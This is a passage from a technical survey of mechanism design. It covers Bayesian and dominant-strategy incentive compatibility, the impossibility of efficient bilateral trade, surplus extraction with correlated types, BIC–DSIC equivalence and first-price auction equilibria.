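The mechanism also depends on the prior, which appears in the payment rule. Suppose the designer computes g for values uniform between −1 and 1, but person 1 knows that t₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. If person 1's value is −0.3, their best report is −0.6. This report blocks the project when t₂ is between 0.3 and 0.6, even though the project is worth building.

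Correlated types cause a different problem, because the designer would compute gᵢ from the beliefs that go with the reported type, while a liar still holds the beliefs of the true type. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call independence very restrictive, since it makes everyone's beliefs common knowledge, and they prove that balanced, efficient BIC mechanisms exist under a weaker condition. In *Incentives and the Existence of Pareto-Optimal Revelation Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet found that such a mechanism exists for nearly all beliefs when there are three or more participants, but that with two there are whole regions of beliefs for which none exists. Their later paper, *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, gives a condition more general than all earlier ones.

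### Trade between one buyer and one seller

Voluntary participation matters most in trade, where either side can refuse the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that a buyer and a seller with private, independent values generally cannot trade efficiently without outside money, even under the Bayesian standard.

The payoff formula gives a short proof. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's value c both lie between a and b, with positive density throughout. Write B(r) and S(r) for the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's values are at most r. Efficiency means they trade whenever v exceeds c, so a buyer with value v trades with probability S(v), and a seller with value c trades with probability 1 − B(c). The buyer's payoff exceeds that of the lowest buyer type by the integral of S from a to v. The seller's worst type is the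 highest, and the seller's payoff exceeds that type's by the integral of 1 − B from c to b.

Now average over types. In the buyer's average, S(r) counts once for every buyer value above r, which gives

G = ∫ₐᵇ S(r)(1 − B(r)) dr.

In the seller's average, 1 − B(r) is weighted by S(r), the probability that the seller's value is below r, which gives G again. The expected gain from trade is also G, because the gain v − c is the length of the interval between c and v, and a point r lies in that interval with probability S(r)(1 − B(r)). So if neither worst type loses by taking part, the two traders together must receive at least 2G on average. Trade creates only G, so an outsider has to supply at least another G. When the two ranges of values overlap only in part, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula for the subsidy integrates the same expression from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest.

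If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, G is the integral of r(1 − r), or 1/6. The subsidy equals the entire expected gain from trade.

Giving up dominance does not reduce this average, but it makes the deficit more predictable. In VCG the buyer pays c and the seller receives v, so the deficit is v − c and can reach 1. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade*, show that a DSIC mechanism with interim participation can keep the deficit to at most 1/4, and that no such mechanism has a lower ceiling. In addition to the VCG price, their buyer pays what the seller would have gained by selling at 1/2, minus that amount's average of 1/8. The seller likewise pays what the buyer would have gained by buying at 1/2, minus 1/8. Neither charge depends on the payer's own report, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy. The actual gain from trade never exceeds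 the sum of the two hypothetical gains, so the deficit never exceeds 1/8 + 1/8. Under the Bayesian standard, the AGV mechanism with fixed payments to the traders runs a deficit of exactly 1/6 every time. Le and colleagues also find that the gap between the best DSIC ceiling and the average deficit shrinks exponentially as the number of traders grows, so the Bayesian advantage becomes negligible in large markets.

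Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades cannot take place. In the uniform case, the payoff formula reduces the budget constraint to the requirement that v − c average at least 1/2 over the trades that take place. Under efficient trade it averages only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gains raises the average with the least loss of total gain. If trade requires a gap v − c of at least k, the average gap is k + (1 − k)/3, which equals 1/2 at k = 1/4. The gap has density 1 − d for d between 0 and 1, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, or 9/64. That is 27/32 of the 1/6 expected under efficient trade, even though only 9/16 of the efficient trades take place.

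A simple bargaining game achieves this maximum. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the buyer names 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller names 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with value 0.6 then offers about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 0.2. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better on average for these priors. A price fixed in advance at 1/2 gives both sides a dominant strategy and yields an expected gain of 8/64. A profit-maximising broker who controls the only channel for trade restricts it further, to cases where the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2.

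The theorem's conclusion can fail when its assumptions do not hold. It assumes densities that are positive throughout, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample without this assumption in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every efficient trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop quasilinear utility and find that efficient trade is possible if people's utility does not respond too strongly to their private information.

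Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that initial ownership also matters. Suppose two partners with uniform values each own half of an asset, and the one with the higher value should end up with all of it. A partner with value v expects to own a share v, so by the payoff formula, their expected gain over keeping their half has slope v − 1/2. The worst-off type is now 1/2, and the gain of type v exceeds that type's by (v − 1/2)²/2, which averages 1/24. The two partners together therefore need 1/12, and reallocating the asset creates 1/6, so no subsidy is necessary. They need so little because a partner who does not know whether they will buy or sell has less reason to misreport in either direction.

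### Taking the whole surplus with side bets

All these results assume independent types. When types are correlated, a person's type contains information about the others' types, and a designer can exploit this by offering bets on what the others will report.

Myerson gives an example with two bidders, each of whom values an item at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. Each bidder therefore thinks that the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The seller sells the item to the bidder who reports the higher value, at that price, and tosses a coin if they tie. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a bet that pays them 15 if the other bidder reports 10 and charges them 30 if the other reports 100.

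For an honest low bidder the bet is fair, since (2/3) × 15 − (1/3) × 30 = 0. A high bidder who pretends to be low expects to lose 15 on the bet, since (1/3) × 15 − (2/3) × 30 = −15. Without the bet, that bidder would expect to gain exactly 15 by lying, from a 1/6 chance of getting the item for 10 instead of 100. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and every type expects a payoff of zero. The seller's expected revenue is 70, which is the whole surplus, compared with 40 in a second-price auction.

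Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy here. A high bidder who knew that the other would report 10 would also report 10, and would gain 60 on average. In a second equilibrium, both bidders always report 10, and the seller gives away the item along with 20 in cash.

The seller can also extract the entire surplus under DSIC. A second-price auction leaves a low bidder with nothing and a high bidder with an expected payoff of 30. The seller adds a participation fee that depends only on the other bidder's report: each bidder receives 30 if the other reports 10, and pays 60 if the other reports 100. The expected fee is 0 for a low bidder and 30 for a high one, which equals each type's expected payoff from the auction. Bidders can't change their own fee, so bidding one's value remains dominant. Expected revenue is again 70.

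*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterises when each version works. Each type's beliefs about the other bidders' types can be written as a list of probabilities. With dominant strategies, a single fee schedule must give every type the right expected fee, which requires solving one linear equation per type. A solution exists for all possible payoffs exactly when the lists are *linearly independent*, meaning that no type's list is a weighted sum of the other types' lists, with negative weights allowed.

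Under the Bayesian standard, each type can have its own bet. For each type, the seller needs a bet that is fair for that type but loses money on average for every other type. The seller can then raise the stakes until no type can profit from lying. Such a bet exists exactly when the type's list is not a weighted average of the other types' lists, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Economists call this condition *convex independence*.

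Convex independence is weaker than linear independence. Suppose a bidder has four types, whose beliefs about a rival with three types are A = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), B = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), C = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and D = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). None of these beliefs is a weighted average of the other three, so Bayesian extraction works. But A + C = B + D, so under any common fee schedule the expected fees of A and C have the same sum as those of B and D. If the payoffs to be extracted do not satisfy the same equation, no dominant-strategy fee can extract them all.

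In 1992, McAfee and Reny found a similar condition for a continuum of types. Under this condition, for any ε > 0, some finite menu of contracts leaves each person with a surplus of at most ε. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) shows by counterexample that exact extraction can still fail, even with infinitely many contracts.

The same kind of bet can also balance the budget. *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2008) adds a second condition on the prior, called identifiability. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for implementing every decision rule with non-negative expected surplus while satisfying interim participation and balancing the budget exactly. The conflict that Myerson and Satterthwaite found under independence therefore disappears when types are suitably correlated.

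### What the bets require

These results imply that people usually gain nothing from their private information, which few economists believe. One reason for doubt is that the mechanisms can require very large bets. If each bidder in the example thought the other had the same value with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3, the two types would have nearly the same beliefs, and only very large bets could separate them. In the Bayesian mechanism, a low bidder would have to pay about 562 when the other reports 100. In the dominant-strategy version, bidders of both types would have to pay about 1,125 in that case, for a chance at an item worth at most 100. At a probability of 0.501, the dominant-strategy fee exceeds 11,000, and at exactly 1/2, no bet can separate the types.

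Few bidders would accept such terms, because risk-averse bidders would refuse a fair bet with large stakes and bidders with limited funds could not pay. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) recounts Robert's result that, with either risk aversion or limited liability, the seller's profit changes continuously with the prior. Bidders keep some surplus when types are independent, so they must also keep some when types are nearly independent. Moderate limits on payments can hurt the seller less when correlation is strong. In Myerson's example, a seller who is not allowed to pay bidders can still earn 66⅔ by keeping the item when both report 10. The bets also work only if bidders cannot withdraw once they know the result. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general if participation must be worthwhile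 ex post.

These mechanisms are also vulnerable to collusion, even when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. In the version with fees, two high-value bidders who both report 10 receive 30 each instead of paying 60 each, and one of them also gets the item for 10. Laffont and Martimort showed that when bidders can form coalitions, the outcome again varies continuously with the prior, so the seller cannot extract the full surplus when bidders' values are nearly independent.

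The seller must also know the bidders' beliefs very precisely. If the fees stay at −30 and 60 but the true probability of equal values is 0.6 instead of 2/3, a low bidder expects to lose 6 and stays away. If the probability is 0.7, a high bidder expects to lose 6 and stays away instead.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study a designer who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some set. The designer can still extract the full surplus if these sets are small and far enough apart, but not if they are large. When the sets overlap richly enough, the designer can offer only a single contract. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a seller who does not know the prior can sometimes use samples from it instead, and identifies the bidders' precise knowledge and interim participation as the unrealistic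 parts of the model.

### When beliefs do not reveal values

Neeman's objection applies even to risk-neutral bidders with unlimited funds who never collude. Side bets reveal a bidder's beliefs, and they extract the surplus only if those beliefs also reveal the bidder's value for the item. Add to Myerson's example a third type, who values the item at 10 but has the beliefs of a bidder with value 100. Any bet is worth the same to both. A bidder with value 100 can therefore imitate the third type and gain 90 more than that type would whenever they get the item. This leads to the same inequality that gives bidders a payoff when types are independent. The seller must either leave the high bidder some surplus or never sell to the third type.

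Neeman applies this to a public good that people pay for voluntarily. People who share beliefs but may have different values can free-ride on each other, however strongly their types are correlated. In his model, the probability of providing the good falls to zero as the number of people grows, even though providing it would be efficient.

How often beliefs reveal values depends on whether the number of types is fixed. Crémer and McLean fix a finite number for each bidder. If the other bidders have enough types, nearly every prior satisfies their condition, just as a square matrix of randomly chosen numbers is almost always invertible. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, object to fixing the number. A seller who finds two priors plausible should also be able to hold a mixture of them, and a mixture of two models with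 two types per bidder usually has four types per bidder. They prove that beliefs reveal values in a mixture only if they do so in both of its components. So if a family of priors contains all its mixtures and at least one prior in which beliefs do not reveal values, the priors in it that allow full extraction are exceptional, in a sense that generalises having probability zero.

The replies use other definitions of "exceptional". Lopomo and colleagues report that Barelli, as well as Chen and Xiong, showed that models in which beliefs determine values are typical in a topological sense, which is based on closeness between priors rather than a generalised volume. Chen and Xiong later proved that full extraction is also typical in this sense. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2015), in *The Genericity of the McAfee-Reny Condition for Full Surplus Extraction*, found that McAfee and Reny's condition is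 also typical in models with a continuum of types. Heifetz and Neeman had themselves noted that, under a standard measure of distance, there are priors with the property and priors without it arbitrarily close to every prior.

A seller has more reason to care how much surplus is lost than whether exact extraction is typical. If the third type in the example is very rare, refusing to sell to it costs little, and in Neeman's two-person example the inefficiency also vanishes as such types become rare. Heifetz and Neeman conjectured that a mechanism designed for one prior can perform much worse under another prior arbitrarily close to it. Their example is a price equal to a bidder's entire value, which loses the sale if the value is slightly lower. A small discount avoids this loss. Chen and Xiong proved more generally that, within a certain class, a mechanism that extracts all but ε of the surplus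 under one prior also does so under every sufficiently close prior. Near independence, however, the stakes still exceed what bidders can pay, even with the discount.

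## When a Bayesian mechanism can be replaced by a dominant-strategy one

When types are independent, the Bayesian standard has the clear advantage of letting the designer balance the budget in every case. If the budget only needs to balance on average, the designer can often replace a BIC mechanism with a DSIC one without any loss. Whether this works depends mainly on how types affect preferences.

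### What the replacement preserves

Sometimes the designer can make a Bayesian mechanism DSIC by changing only the payments. For example, second-price payments do this for the decision rule of a symmetric first-price auction. Mookherjee and Reichelstein showed in 1992 that new payments are generally enough only if the rule is monotone in each agent's report, whatever the others report. If it is monotone only on average over the others' reports, the allocation has to change too.

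For a single object and independent private values, Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* that every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives each type of each bidder the same interim chance of winning and the same expected payment. Myerson's optimal auction was already DSIC, but this theorem covers every BIC auction, including inefficient and unprofitable ones.

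In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) extended the result to any finite set of alternatives. In their model, participant i's payoff from alternative k is aᵢᵏxᵢ + cᵢᵏ plus any money received, where the type xᵢ is a single number, independent of the others' types, and aᵢᵏ is not negative. This covers many auctions, public projects and bilateral trade. They prove that every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same interim payoff for each type and the same expected welfare. Expected payments are also the same, so a seller's expected revenue is unchanged. If nobody expected to lose by taking part in the original mechanism, nobody loses in the new one, whatever types the others have.

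The budget, however, may balance only on average. In the uniform trading example, the best BIC mechanism with a balanced budget produced an expected gain of 9/64, while a fixed price of 1/2 produced 8/64. A DSIC mechanism also achieves 9/64 if an outsider absorbs the imbalances. The traders exchange the item whenever v is at least c + 1/4, the buyer pays c + 1/4, and the seller receives v − 1/4. Neither trader's report affects their own price, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The outsider pays v − c − 1/2 per trade, which averages zero, but can gain up to 1/4 or lose up to 1/2 on a single trade. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, an earlier working paper by Goeree and Kushnir (2011), therefore restricts the equivalence to designers whose other constraints apply ex ante or interim.

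The replacement can also change the outcome in a particular case. Gershkov and colleagues describe a regulator who awards an innovation to whichever of two firms would save more from it, but withholds it if the savings are too far apart, so that one firm cannot drive out the other. Suppose savings are uniform between 0 and 1 and the largest permitted difference is 0.3. A firm with saving x then wins with interim probability x or 0.3, whichever is smaller. In the DSIC replacement, the firm wins with that probability whatever its rival reports. If the savings are 0.9 and 0.1, the regulator would have withheld the innovation, but the replacement gives it to the firm with the larger saving with probability 0.3. Both firms' interim payoffs are unchanged, but the replacement can let one firm drive out the other, which the regulator's rule was meant to prevent.

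### Why a monotone allocation exists

Suppose Alice and Bob each value a project at 1 or 2, with equal probability. The left side of this table shows the probabilities with which the designer builds the project, and the right side shows the probabilities that replace them.

| | Original: Bob 1 | Original: Bob 2 | Average | New: Bob 1 | New: Bob 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
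| Alice 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

In the original, a higher report raises Alice's average chance of getting the project from 0.3 to 0.6, so some payments make it BIC. But if Bob reports 1, a higher report lowers her chance by 0.2. If she values the project at 2, she needs at least 0.4 in compensation to report honestly. If she values it at 1, any compensation above 0.2 gives her a reason to report 2. No payment satisfies both conditions.

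The replacement subtracts 0.25 from the two cells where the reports agree and adds 0.25 to the two where they differ. The averages stay the same for both Alice and Bob, and expected welfare is still 1.5. A higher report now raises the chance by 0.3 whatever the other person reports, so charging 0.45 more for it makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Any shift between 0.1 and 0.4 would have restored monotonicity, but 0.25 minimises the sum of the squared probabilities.

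Gershkov and colleagues use the same minimisation to prove the general theorem. Let qᵏ(x) be the probability of alternative k after reports x, and let vᵢ(x) be the sum of aᵢᵏqᵏ(x) over the alternatives. Then vᵢ(x) is the rate at which i's payoff grows with i's type, which in a single-item auction is i's chance of winning. As with a single item, BIC requires only that the average of vᵢ never falls as i's type rises, while DSIC requires this of vᵢ itself. They consider all allocations that keep the original average of vᵢ for every participant and type, and the original overall probability of each alternative, and choose one that minimises the expected sum of vᵢ(x)² over the participants.

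Suppose this allocation is not monotone. Then for some participant j, vⱼ falls when j's type rises from y to z while the others report r. Since the average of vⱼ does not fall, vⱼ must rise from y to z for some other set of reports r′. At r, we mix a little of the lottery for type z into the lottery for type y, and the same amount of the lottery for y into the one for z. We do the same at r′. The change at r raises vⱼ for type z and the change at r′ lowers it, and we can choose the amounts so that they cancel. When all types are equally likely, nobody else's averages change, because each mixture leaves the total over y and z the same. But mixing brings unequal values closer together, which reduces the sum of squares, so the allocation did not minimise it, a contradiction.

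Gershkov and colleagues cover continuous uniform types by taking increasingly fine grids, and for other distributions they replace each type with its percentile. Squares are convenient, but any strictly convex function would work. The method comes from a 1991 theorem by Gutmann and three co-authors about functions with given averages. The theorem is related to the mathematics of computed tomography. In *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2011) point out that the difficulty is keeping the new probabilities within their original bounds.

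The replacement usually needs lotteries, even if the original mechanism, like the regulator's rule, had none. Yang and Yang (2025) prove in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* that, with two participants and two alternatives, a BIC mechanism can match the payoffs of a DSIC mechanism without lotteries only if the two mechanisms already agree in every case. When the replacement uses a lottery, participants have to trust the designer to draw it honestly.

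### Three alternatives

For a single object, preserving each bidder's interim payoffs also preserves the interim probability of winning. With three alternatives, a dominant-strategy replacement may be unable to preserve the interim probability of each one. Suppose a town can build a tunnel, a bridge or neither, and a resident's value for either project rises one for one with their type. There are two residents, and each is equally likely to have a low or high type. The following version of Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi's counterexample gives probabilities in twentieths.

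| | Both low | One low, one high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: tunnel | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Original: bridge | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Original: either | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| Replacement: tunnel | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Replacement: bridge | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Replacement: either | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Only the total probability of building matters for incentives. In the original rule, this total averages 6 for a low type and 8 for a high type, so the rule is BIC. It is not DSIC, because against a low type a higher report lowers the total from 10 to 2. A replacement that keeps a low type's average chance of a tunnel must have first and middle tunnel entries that sum to 2, so the middle one is at most 2. Similarly, keeping a high type's average chance of a bridge limits the middle bridge entry to 2. The middle column's total is therefore at most 4. Since the first two columns must still sum to 12, the total when both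 types are low is at least 8, so the replacement is not monotone either.

The replacement in the table preserves only the averages of the totals and each project's overall probability, which is enough to keep interim payoffs and expected welfare the same. It makes the tunnel more likely for low types than for high types, reversing the original pattern. A designer who cares which types get which project, perhaps because later generations will also use it, could reasonably reject the replacement.

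### Interdependent values and correlated types

If values are private, the interim chances of winning determine expected welfare, but when values are interdependent it also matters which rivals a bidder wins against, so preserving the averages can reduce welfare. Gershkov and colleagues adapt an example by Eric Maskin in which each of two bidders has a signal of 1 or 10, equally likely, and values an item at their own signal plus twice the other's. The item is therefore worth more to the bidder with the lower signal. Always giving it to that bidder would produce expected welfare of 18.75, but no BIC mechanism can do this because a low signal would win more often than a high one. The best BIC mechanism achieves 16.875. It withholds the item when both signals are low and, when they differ, gives it to the bidder with the lower signal with probability 3/4. Under EPIC, the natural counterpart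 of DSIC here, the best mechanism is a coin toss, which yields 16.5. A loss also occurs with weaker interdependence.

Correlation breaks the payoff formula but can make replacement easier. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation: The Case of Correlated Types* (Kushnir, 2013) considers private values and finite sets of types whose beliefs are linearly independent, as in Crémer and McLean's condition for full extraction under DSIC. For every BIC mechanism, Kushnir finds a DSIC mechanism with the same interim payoffs and at least as much welfare. He starts from VCG, which maximises welfare, and adds a payment to each participant that depends only on the others' reports. Suppose two bidders each have a low or high value, and each expects the other to have the same value with probability 3/4. To raise a low type's expected payoff by h₁ and a high type's by h₂, the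 designer pays the bidder (3h₁ − h₂)/2 if the rival reports low and (3h₂ − h₁)/2 if the rival reports high. The construction works even if preferences are not linear and types have several parameters.

The DSIC replacement may not be exactly equivalent because it may produce more welfare than the original BIC mechanism. If the item must be sold and bidders' values are correlated, a BIC mechanism can always give it to the bidder with the lower value, and no DSIC mechanism is that inefficient. If some alternative is worst for everyone, such as not selling, the designer can match the original welfare by sometimes choosing it. But Kushnir's payments are side bets, so they can leave participants worse off ex post. If beliefs are not linearly independent, DSIC mechanisms can achieve less than BIC mechanisms, as Crémer and McLean showed.

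### Several items

With independent private values, the equivalence can still fail if a type consists of several numbers. Gershkov and colleagues consider two identical units and two bidders. Each bidder values a first and a second unit at (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3), with equal probability, and the seller must sell both. The best BIC mechanism earns 191/45 and the best DSIC mechanism 190/45. The BIC mechanism gives both units to a (1, 1) bidder with probability 0.5 but to a (2, 1) bidder with probability 0.45 when the rival's type is (1, 1). No payment makes honest reporting a dominant strategy under this allocation, because a (2, 1) bidder would need at least 0.15 in compensation to report honestly, while anything above 0.1 would tempt a (1, 1) bidder to lie.

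Describing each bidder's type by a single number does not guarantee that a Bayesian mechanism can be replaced by a dominant-strategy one if payoffs are nonlinear in that number. We can label the three types 1, 2 and 5, and suppose that a bidder of type y values one unit at y and two units at y²/6 + y/2 + 4/3. These formulas reproduce all the values in the example, so the revenue gap is the same.

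*On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction* (Yao, 2016) gives exact formulas for the maximum revenue from selling two different items to any number of buyers. Each buyer independently values each item at a with probability p and at b > a otherwise, and values both items together at the sum. With two buyers and values of 1 or 2 with equal probability, selling the items separately earns 3, the best DSIC mechanism earns 25/8 = 3.125, and the best BIC mechanism earns 51/16 = 3.1875, which is 2% more than the best DSIC mechanism.

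The DSIC mechanism offers a buyer both items for 3 if the rival values each at 1, and otherwise charges 2 for each item. The BIC mechanism makes one additional sale, when both buyers value the same item at 2 and the other at 1. It sells the lower-valued item for 1 to one of them, chosen by a coin toss. This case has probability 1/8, so it adds 1/8 to expected revenue.

The extra sale gives a buyer who values both items at 2 a reason to understate one value. If the rival also reports a value of 1 for that item, the buyer has an even chance of getting it for 1, an expected gain of 1/2. If the rival's low value is for the other item, the buyer gains nothing by lying. Under DSIC, the seller must deter whichever lie is profitable against each rival report, so an honest buyer with two high values must keep an extra 1/2 whenever the rival has exactly one. A buyer has two high values with probability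 1/4, and the rival has exactly one with probability 1/2, so the expected cost for two buyers is 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, which cancels the gain from the extra sale.

Under BIC, the buyer has to choose which value to understate without knowing the rival's type. Each lie succeeds with probability 1/4 and raises the buyer's expected payoff by 1/8. An extra expected payoff of 1/8 therefore deters both lies, and it costs the seller only 2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/16.

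Yao proves that in this family of auctions, the maximum revenue is the same under BIC and DSIC exactly when selling the items separately is optimal, which is when b is at least a(1 + p)/(1 − p). With p = 1/2, b must be at least three times a. He also cites his earlier result that the best BIC revenue never exceeds a fixed multiple of the best DSIC revenue when values are independent. No such limit exists for correlated values.

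### Incentive rank

*Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) determines exactly which preferences guarantee that a BIC mechanism can be replaced by a DSIC one. Whitmeyer fixes a finite set of types T, a finite set of prizes X, and the value u(t, x) of each prize to each type. Everything else can vary, including the number of participants, the independent prior and the available alternatives. The prior gives every type positive probability, and each alternative gives every participant a lottery over prizes. Whitmeyer calls preferences *universally robustifiable* if, in all these environments, every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart with the same interim payoffs and expected welfare.

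The test uses a matrix of utility differences. Choose any baseline type t₀ and baseline prize x₀, and let

D(t, x) = u(t, x) − u(t, x₀) − u(t₀, x) + u(t₀, x₀).

This is how much more type t gains than type t₀ from exchanging x₀ for x. The *incentive rank* is the rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent rows. It does not depend on the baselines. If the rank is zero, all types value every exchange of prizes equally. If it is one, every row is a multiple of one row, so types differ only in how strongly they respond to one common scale. For example, delivery services may differ in speed, and customers in how much they value an hour saved. If customers also differ independently in how much they care about careful handling, the rank is two.

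The rank is at most one if and only if utility has the form

u(t, x) = M(t)f(x) + m(t) + g(x),

where M and m depend only on the type, and f and g only on the prize. In one direction, substituting this formula into D gives (M(t) − M(t₀))(f(x) − f(x₀)), a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row. In the other, suppose D has rank one, and choose a type t̂ and a prize x̂ for which D(t̂, x̂) is not zero. Then D(t, x)D(t̂, x̂) = D(t, x̂)D(t̂, x) for every t and x. The formula follows if we take M(t) = D(t, x̂), f(x) = D(t̂, x)/D(t̂, x̂), m(t) = u(t, x₀) and g(x) = u(t₀, x) − u(t₀, x₀). If D is zero everywhere, M and f can be zero.

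Whitmeyer proves that preferences are universally robustifiable if and only if their incentive rank is at most one. When the rank is at most one, m(t) does not affect incentives, and all types with the same M(t) compare reports in the same way. He merges these types by averaging the mechanism over them, applies the theorem of Gershkov and colleagues to the number M(t), and then extends the resulting DSIC mechanism to the original types.

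The function M need not be linear, which helps explain the earlier nonlinear example. That example fails because the values of one and two units do not change in proportion across types. Compared with type (1, 1), and measured from receiving no units, type (2, 1) gains 1 more from one unit and 1 more from two, while type (5, 3) gains 4 more and 6 more. These differences form the rows (1, 1) and (4, 6), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is two.

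For the other half of the theorem, Whitmeyer constructs a counterexample with three types, A, B and C, and three alternatives, 0, 1 and 2. Alice's values for the alternatives are (0, 0, 0) if she is type A, (0, 1, 2) if B and (0, −1, 1) if C. Bob's values are the negatives of these. All types are equally likely and independent. The BIC mechanism chooses as follows, with total value in brackets.

| | Bob A | Bob B | Bob C |
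|---|---|---|---|
| Alice A | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| Alice B | 2 (2) | 0 (0) | 1 (2) |
| Alice C | 2 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

When Bob is type C, Alice pays 2 if she reports B and 1 if she reports C, and Bob pays 2 if Alice reports C. There are no other payments. Alice's type B has an interim payoff of 1/3, and every other type of either person has 0. Expected welfare is 6/9 = 2/3.

The mechanism saves money in the same way as Yao's. When Bob is type A, Alice of type B values the alternative chosen for type C at 1 more than type C does. When Bob is type C, she values the alternative chosen for type A at 1 more than type A does. Imitating either type would give her 1/3 more on average than that type gets. Under BIC, she must choose one lie before knowing Bob's type. Types A and C both average 0, so an expected payoff of 1/3 deters both lies. A DSIC mechanism with the same outcomes would have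 to leave her the extra 1 in both cases, so her average would have to be at least 2/3 if types A and C still averaged 0. Whitmeyer proves that every DSIC mechanism that keeps the original interim payoffs has expected welfare of at most 5/9, even with lotteries. He adds up four truthfulness inequalities for each person, which limits how often the valuable alternatives can occur.

Any preferences of rank two or more contain three types and three prizes whose utility differences are independent in this sense. Whitmeyer reproduces the counterexample on a smaller scale by slightly changing the probabilities in a common lottery over these prizes. He then gives the remaining types small positive probabilities and shows that the failure persists.

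With at most two types or two prizes, the rank cannot exceed one, because the baseline row and column contain only zeros. A Bayesian mechanism for a single item that a bidder either gets or does not get can therefore always be replaced by a dominant-strategy one. With at least three types and three prizes, rank one requires (|T| − 2)(|X| − 2) independent conditions on the values, which is one condition for three of each and nine for five of each. Values drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy these conditions with probability zero.

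A rank above one guarantees only that some BIC mechanism, in some environment, has no DSIC counterpart, so replacement may still lose little or no revenue. Yao's buyers have preferences of rank two, yet a seller who uses a DSIC mechanism loses no revenue when b is at least three times a, and only 2% in the numerical example above. Incentive rank also does not measure how much knowledge or computation a mechanism requires. Truth-telling is dominant in the replacement whatever participants believe, but the designer chose its probabilities to match averages under a particular prior, and the averages may not match under another. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) instead compares the revenue that a seller can guarantee without knowing the prior.

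## Computing an equilibrium when no strategy is dominant

Replacing a Bayesian mechanism with a dominant-strategy one can make participants' decisions much easier without changing any expected payoff. A bidder in a second-price auction only needs to know their own value, but in a first-price auction each bidder's best bid depends on how the others bid, so finding an equilibrium means solving for everyone's strategy at once. Computer scientists have shown that, for several versions of the first-price auction, there is probably no fast way to do this, even when the prior is known exactly.

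### Two bidders, two equations

Suppose two bidders have independent values with distribution functions F₁ and F₂ and densities f₁ and f₂. Let φ₁(b) be the value at which bidder 1 bids b, and φ₂(b) the value at which bidder 2 does. A bid of b by bidder 1 wins if bidder 2's value is below φ₂(b), so with value v, bidder 1 chooses b to maximise

(v − b)F₂(φ₂(b)).

In equilibrium the derivative with respect to b is zero at v = φ₁(b). This gives the first equation below, and bidder 2's problem gives the second:

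φ₂′(b) = F₂(φ₂(b)) / [f₂(φ₂(b)) (φ₁(b) − b)]

φ₁′(b) = F₁(φ₁(b)) / [f₁(φ₁(b)) (φ₂(b) − b)]

Each bidder's strategy appears in the equation for the other's, and the end points cause further difficulty. If values start at zero, so do the bids, and both right-hand sides become zero divided by zero at that point. At the top, the two bidders must share the same highest bid, since neither gains by bidding above the other's maximum, but that bid is not known in advance. A numerical solver can try a value for it, follow the equations downwards, and try another if the two strategies do not both reach zero.

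When the bidders are alike, the two equations become one, which is why the uniform case has such a simple solution. A shortcut also exists for the earlier asymmetric example, with one value uniform between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 2. F/f then equals φ for both bidders, so φ₂′(φ₁ − b) = φ₂ and φ₁′(φ₂ − b) = φ₁. The sum of these says that φ₁φ₂ and b(φ₁ + φ₂) have the same derivative. Both are zero at b = 0, so they are equal everywhere. At the highest bid the values are 1 and 2, which gives 2 = 3b, so the highest bid is 2/3. Substituting back leaves one equation with one unknown function, and the solution is

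φ₁(b) = 2b/(1 + 3b²/4) and φ₂(b) = 2b/(1 − 3b²/4).

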